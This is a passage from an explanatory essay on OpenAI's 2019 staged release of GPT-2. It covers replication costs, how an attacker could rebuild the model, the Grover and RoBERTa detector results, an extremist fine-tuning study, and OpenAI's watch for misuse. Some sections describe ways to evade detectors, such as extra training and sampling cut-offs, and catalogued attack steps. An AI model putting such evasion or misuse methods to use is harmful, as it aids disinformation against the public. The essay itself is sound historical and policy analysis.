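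*Pretrained AI Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2019) estimates that training OpenAI's own model cost $250,000, excluding the cost of choosing the design and tuning the settings, but does not show how it reached that number. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put the cost at $43,008, based on 32 TPUs running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each.

| Figure | What it counts |
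|---|---|
| €600–800 | Leahy's own spending |
| About $43,000 | Leahy's free TPU time, at his own estimate |
| About $50,000 | One OpenGPT-2 run at cloud prices |
| $500,000 | All ten OpenGPT-2 models |
| Under $10,000 | Gokaslan's guess for one slow run |
| $250,000 | OpenAI's training of GPT-2, according to Varshney and colleagues |
| About $43,000 | OpenAI's training of GPT-2, according to Karpathy |

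Karpathy's estimate is more convincing because he shows his calculation, and the result is close to both the students' price for a similar run and Jeremy Howard's estimate from February 2019. But someone starting out should have budgeted for more than one run. The students had to train nine more models to learn that their first was the best, and Leahy's one full run failed.

These prices have since fallen sharply. In July 2024 Karpathy trained a model with GPT-2's full 1,558 million parameters in 24 hours on one server with eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips, for $672 (Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024)). He warned that his evaluations were not comprehensive. In January 2026 he spent $73 to train a model that outperformed GPT-2, in about three hours. That is roughly 600 times cheaper than his estimate for the original, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year.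 By 5 February he had cut the time to 2.76 hours, according to the project's leaderboard on Mintlify. The software company Apidog reports a newer record of 1.65 hours, for under $50.

"Beat" here refers to a benchmark score called CORE, an average over 22 tests. GPT-2 scores 0.2565 on it and Karpathy's January model 0.2585. The January model departs from the 2019 recipe. It has 24 layers, half as many as GPT-2, and in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* he credits newer chips, faster software, a better optimizer and cleaner training text. Nobody could have bought this combination in 2019, so the $73 is no guide to what an attacker would have had to pay then. It does show that keeping a model of this kind secret would not have worked for long.

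A copy can match the original model on one benchmark but not on another. In *Reproducing GPT2 125M* (2025), the blogger suzyahyah trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2 on OpenWebText. It matched the original on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, but not on LAMBADA or in its perplexity on WikiText.

### What an attacker could have done in 2019

Two catalogues of AI security cases now include the Brown project. One is ATLAS, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. PromptRiskDB's *GPT-2 Model Replication*, a summary of the ATLAS entry, classes the case as an "exercise" and presents the students' work as the steps of an attack: find a similar public model, rebuild the dataset, change the code and train. In the other catalogue, the AI Vulnerability Database, AVID (2023) concludes that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have rebuilt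 GPT-2 and misused it before defenders were ready. AVID files the case under "model theft", an odd label because the students took nothing from OpenAI that it had not published.

The two projects are good evidence of how much skill an attacker would have needed. Leahy thought that most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done what he did, and Gokaslan told WIRED that a high school student could probably manage it with guidance. Leahy's scores suggest that such estimates were a little optimistic in the spring, but they were roughly right after Grover's code came out.

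The replications are weaker evidence that outsiders could afford to rebuild the model, because neither team paid for its computing. A government could easily have afforded $50,000, or even $500,000. Spending that much would have been a serious gamble for a small spam business, and nobody is known to have tried Gokaslan's slow run for under $10,000. Such a business might have got the computing for free, as the students did. Leahy wrote that Google had asked him for no formal qualifications, and Gokaslan knew someone at a startup with spare Google credits. But the large grants went to a student who had sent Google useful feedback and to two others with a personal introduction, and a stranger with something to hide might not have received as much.

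Solaiman and colleagues similarly conceded that "motivated actors can still replicate results" whatever OpenAI held back. They divided possible attackers into people with few skills and little money, people who could program well enough to build a malicious product, and well-resourced groups such as those working for states. They expected staged release to affect mainly the first two groups.

A state-backed team could also have moved faster than the students. Zellers and colleagues built Grover, a comparable model, in about two months, starting in April and finishing in late May. An equally skilled team that started on the day of OpenAI's announcement might have had its own GPT-2 by mid-April, before OpenAI released even its second-smallest model.

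The announcement may have encouraged people to try. Varshney and colleagues point out that knowing something is possible often spurs people more than a detailed description of how to do it does. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into "something magical, something scary", and that this made it much cooler to build.

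## Who held back, who released, and what misuse was seen

### Leahy's reversal

Leahy built his model intending to release it, and on 6 June 2019 he announced in a long essay that he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone changed his mind. He had once admired OpenAI, but he told Shevlane that when it withheld GPT-2, it had looked to him like "a big entity that's hoarding information" out of corporate greed. He also thought an open model might push people to get better at dealing with misinformation online. He didn't expect detectors to do this for them, because he thought people who rely on a detector only move their trust from their own judgement to a machine.

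Leahy emailed OpenAI when the essay went up, and by the next day he had spoken with Jack Clark and two of GPT-2's creators on a call. Clark went into more detail about misuse than the February post had, and brought up Russia's disinformation campaign during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy was more worried about the harms afterward, but he still meant to release the model.

Buck Shlegeris, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely, persuaded Leahy with a different argument. He told Leahy that releasing the model would probably do little direct harm, but that the makers of far more powerful systems will need time to check them and may not take it if they feel pressure to rush. OpenAI had taken its time over GPT-2, and Shlegeris wanted this kind of caution to become normal before anyone built something dangerous.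 Leahy agreed at once. He told Shevlane that the existing norm was "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and he did not want people to remember him for breaking a better one. On 13 June he announced that he would not release the model.

On the same day, he admitted that the model was weaker than the smallest GPT-2. He argued in his *Addendum* that releasing it would still have a "non-zero effect", because someone could save computing power by starting from his weights and improving them.

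Members of an online forum on rationality and AI disagreed about the value of Leahy's decision to withhold his model. One called it purely symbolic, arguing that Leahy gave up nothing by withholding a model that didn't work, that the decision let him feel part of history, and that he had listened to respected people because they treated him with respect. Another replied that an hour with OpenAI's friendly and prestigious staff had not changed Leahy's mind, so his stated reasons probably mattered more than status. Leahy accepted that the decision was symbolic.

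If Shlegeris was right, Leahy's decision to hold back still had value as a symbol, because people learn norms from visible examples. But it is poor evidence that someone with a good copy would have done the same. Two months later the Brown students had a good copy and released it. The outcome was also partly luck. Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have contacted Leahy if Leahy had raised the matter with OpenAI privately.

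### The companies that waited, and Salesforce

Several companies withheld their larger models in 2019. In August, OpenAI cited some of them as evidence that coordination between labs was "difficult, but possible". Hugging Face published a chatbot demonstration based on GPT-2 in May but did not release the large version of the model. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345M-parameter version of its text generator, HAIM, and pointed out that this was no bigger than the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. NVIDIA trained Megatron, a model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2, and published the training code but not the weights.

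These companies did not necessarily share OpenAI's view of the danger. Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee, told Shevlane that NVIDIA had withheld its weights to avoid bad press. The claim is second-hand, but it makes sense commercially, since the code alone was enough to help NVIDIA sell chips.

Salesforce, a business software company, released the weights of its model CTRL in September. CTRL had 1.6 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-2, and was easier to steer. For example, a user could ask for text in the style of Reddit's conspiracy theory forum. Some researchers had said that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be much use to a propagandist, and CTRL removed part of that difficulty.

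Its makers argued that other scientists needed the model to reproduce their results and that defenders needed it to study misuse. They also thought voluntary moratoriums among scientists were inadequate for governing misuse. They discussed the release with the Partnership on AI beforehand and asked users not to promote violence or hate with the model, though they acknowledged the request had no legal force.

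Neither Salesforce nor the Brown students spoke to OpenAI's policy team before releasing their models. This was a practical weakness of staged release, since OpenAI could not easily ask people to wait if it didn't know what they were building. Solaiman and colleagues recommended better communication channels between labs for this reason. They wrote that before the February announcement, OpenAI had not known whether or how quickly other labs would publish similar systems.

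### Grover and the case for releasing generators

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, who built Grover, saw machine-written fake news as a serious threat and concluded that researchers should therefore share their models. They argued in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) that defenders need strong text generators because the best detector of a model's writing is the model itself.

Grover came in three sizes and used the same network design as GPT-2. The team trained it on 120 gigabytes of news. The training data included each article's headline, date, authors and web domain, so a user could supply these and get a matching article. Collecting the data cost $10,000, and training the largest model cost about $25,000. When the team asked paid online workers to rate articles for trustworthiness, human-written propaganda scored 2.19 out of 3, and Grover's rewrites scored 2.42.

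The team tested detection by training several models on 5,000 articles written by Grover and 5,000 written by people, then having them classify 8,000 new ones. The largest Grover was right about 92% of the time when the machine-written articles were its own. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the best existing detectors reached 73%, according to the paper's abstract.

This comparison is uneven because the Grover detector had 1.5 billion parameters and the others had at most 355 million. On the same articles, a Grover with 355 million parameters scored 79.5%, a GPT-2 of the same size scored 70.1%, and Google's BERT, with 340 million, scored 68.0%. Grover was still the best at recognising Grover-generated text, but more than half of the larger Grover's lead over GPT-2 came from its size.

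Grover's advantage probably comes from the way it picks words. At each step it considers only the likeliest candidates, for example those that together have 96% of the probability, and ignores the rest. People sometimes use the unlikely words too. If each word in a human text has a 96% chance of being among the likely ones, the chance that all of the first hundred are is

$$0.96^{100}\approx 1.7\%$$

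A long text with no unlikely words is therefore suspicious, and a detector can best identify it when the detector and the generator treat the same words as unlikely. If a forger lets the generator choose from every word instead, odd choices accumulate and the text drifts away from normal language, which a detector can also pick up. Zellers and colleagues found that detection was hardest when the cut-off was between 94% and 98%.

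Solaiman and colleagues agreed that releasing generators has benefits, but answered that it also "enables misuse itself" and that the defences can fail. Their own experiments weakened the Grover paper's argument. They built a detector from RoBERTa, a model designed to analyse text, not to write it. It detected the output of the 1.5B GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy and consistently beat detectors of the same size built from GPT-2. Zellers and colleagues themselves reported that a version of Grover trained to detect only Grover's articles could recognise news written by the largest GPT-2 with 96% accuracy.

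Defenders could do a lot with samples of a model's writing, and OpenAI had published samples from all four sizes of GPT-2 in May. But defenders needed the weights to study what an attacker could do by training the model further. This is a narrower reason to share the weights than the Grover team's, and sharing them with selected researchers would partly meet the need.

The team did not fully follow its own argument in May either. It published the smaller generators, the training code and detectors of every size, but gave the largest generator only to researchers who asked. Rowan Zellers told Shevlane that he wasn't worried about the model, because the detectors were a good enough defence for the time being. He said he had held it back partly because a full release might "rub people the wrong way".

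Shevlane doubted that this arrangement was secure. Zellers checked applicants by searching for their names on Google. An attacker might also have been able to recover the generator from the public detector, which was an adapted copy of it. Grover wrote better fake news than GPT-2, so a Grover model of the same size as a public GPT-2 model was not necessarily as safe to release. In September the team also published the largest generator, arguing that several other large models were already public, a justification that became easier to make with each such release.

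### How long the delay lasted

Shevlane estimates that staged release kept a model like the 1.5B GPT-2 out of a malicious actor's reach for about four to seven months. He conducted interviews between 2019 and 2021 and also drew on blog posts and Twitter. Interviews are a good way to learn why people released or withheld their models, though participants may remember their motives as better than they were. Readers can check the length of the delay against the public dates.

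| Date in 2019 | What became available | Time since 14 February |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Largest Grover, to researchers who emailed | About 3½ months |
| 20 August | OpenAI's 774M model | 6 months |
| 22 August | The Brown students' 1.5B model | 6 months |
| September | CTRL and the largest Grover | About 7 months |
| 5 November | OpenAI's 1.5B model | Almost 9 months |

Someone who wanted to download a comparable model had to wait six months, or seven if the Brown model is excluded for being slightly weaker than the original. The lower figure of four months applies to an attacker willing to send Zellers a plausible email or train a model with Grover's code. OpenAI's last eleven weeks of withholding added very little, because anyone could download the Brown model from late August.

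### What OpenAI learned in the meantime

OpenAI used the nine months to study how convincing GPT-2's writing was, how easily extremists could adapt the model, and whether software could detect its writing. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain ran the surveys on how convincing it was. In the early surveys, a person picked the best samples, as a propagandist might. For the last survey, which Solaiman and colleagues include in their report, OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements. Every story began from the first sentence of the same New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship.

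Two hundred people per model each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale of 1 to 10, the 355M model averaged 6.07, the 774M model 6.72 and the 1.5B model 6.91. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant. Some readers suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written the story. Many explained away the mistakes they noticed because the story as a whole seemed plausible.

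OpenAI wrote in November that the small gain from 774M to 1.5B made it more inclined to release the largest model. This is reasonable, but the gain from 355M to 774M was larger by the same measure, and OpenAI had already released the 774M model in August. In the post announcing that release, it reported an earlier survey in which 72% of one group found hand-picked GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, and said that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

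The second study came from the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California. Its researchers collected four sets of texts: manifestos by white-supremacist killers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist writings, and Marxist-Leninist works including Mao's *Little Red Book*. They trained a separate copy of GPT-2 further on each set and had each copy continue the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is".

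Each model soon picked up the vocabulary of its sources, and a program that sorted the outputs by topic could largely separate the four ideologies. Some outputs strayed from their ideology, including one from the white-supremacist model that called for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because one of its source texts quotes opposing arguments to refute them. The study showed that a group could use a collection of its own propaganda to get GPT-2 to produce more. It did not test whether the generated text would recruit anyone, and extremist groups already had people who could write propaganda.

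The same researchers ran the outputs through Grover's public detector, which missed most of them but almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated. They thought the detector could still be useful against a network of accounts. With so few false positives, even one or two flagged posts in a hundred are a reason to look more closely.

OpenAI's own detector was 95% accurate, but most of the posts it flagged could still be human-written if machine-written posts were rare. Suppose that 1% of a million posts come from a machine, and that the detector is right 95% of the time about both human and machine posts. It will catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 written by people, so about five in six of its flags will be wrong. This is why OpenAI thought a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. An attacker could make detection harder by training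 the model further. When OpenAI did this with Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its simpler detectors fell to 76%. OpenAI recommended that platforms also look at how quickly an account posts, who it is connected to and how many accounts share an internet address.

### The search for misuse

OpenAI also watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues report that people there discussed misusing GPT-2, mainly because of the press coverage, but that the talk had died down by mid-May. Those involved understood little about machine learning. In November some people were still discussing using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found nobody writing the code to do it. OpenAI summed this up as "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

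This kind of monitoring is best at finding the least capable attackers, because they plan in public. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, and admitted that it could not rule out work by states or sophisticated criminals, who could also most easily have trained their own models.

The lack of visible misuse does not show whether the delay helped. Withholding the model may have stopped spammers from using it, or spammers may never have much wanted it. Telling which is true would require knowing what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February.

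By 5 November, the 774M model had been public for eleven weeks, and readers found it about as credible as the largest one, yet OpenAI saw no wave of abuse. This is partial evidence against the more urgent fears of February, at least about unskilled attackers, but eleven weeks is a short time in which to build and run a spam operation. Solaiman and colleagues expected the danger to grow once somebody made an interface that unskilled people could use, but could not predict when that would happen.

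The lack of misuse was only one reason for the final release. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the number of similar models already available had also contributed. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy was no longer workable. The replications therefore left OpenAI with little reason to extend its plan, though they did not force the company to abandon it.

### Clark's reassessment in 2024

Clark (2024) wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 375*, that all the misuses OpenAI listed in 2019 had since happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and that they had so far done less damage than he had expected. He said the most disruptive use of language models had been one OpenAI did not list, churning out low-grade text to make money online. If he is right, few attackers wanted GPT-2 even after they could have it, and the delay probably prevented little direct harm. This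 is the judgement of one well-placed observer who gives no figures for misuse, though it goes against his own earlier position.

Clark thought the mistake came partly from asking what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, when very few groups in the world had OpenAI's skills. Widespread abuse came only after there were tools as simple as ChatGPT. He also thought OpenAI should have run more experiments before making its claims. It had tested fake news on readers, for example, but had run no experiment to support its warning about impersonation.

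Clark also suspected that there would have been fewer replications if OpenAI had released the model, because fewer people would have wanted to prove it wrong. This explanation fits Leahy, who was drawn to GPT-2 because it was off limits, and the Brown students, who set out to show that anyone could copy it. It is less convincing for CTRL, which Clark also lists, since Salesforce had its own reasons to want a model that was easier to control.

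Clark's last objection was that nobody can control a technology that gets cheaper so quickly. He put the price of training GPT-2 at up to $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024. But OpenAI had only proposed a delay, which ended long before the price fell that far. By 2024 Clark had become wary of proposals to license AI developers, though he still wanted governments to monitor what AI systems can do, as OpenAI had suggested in its original post.
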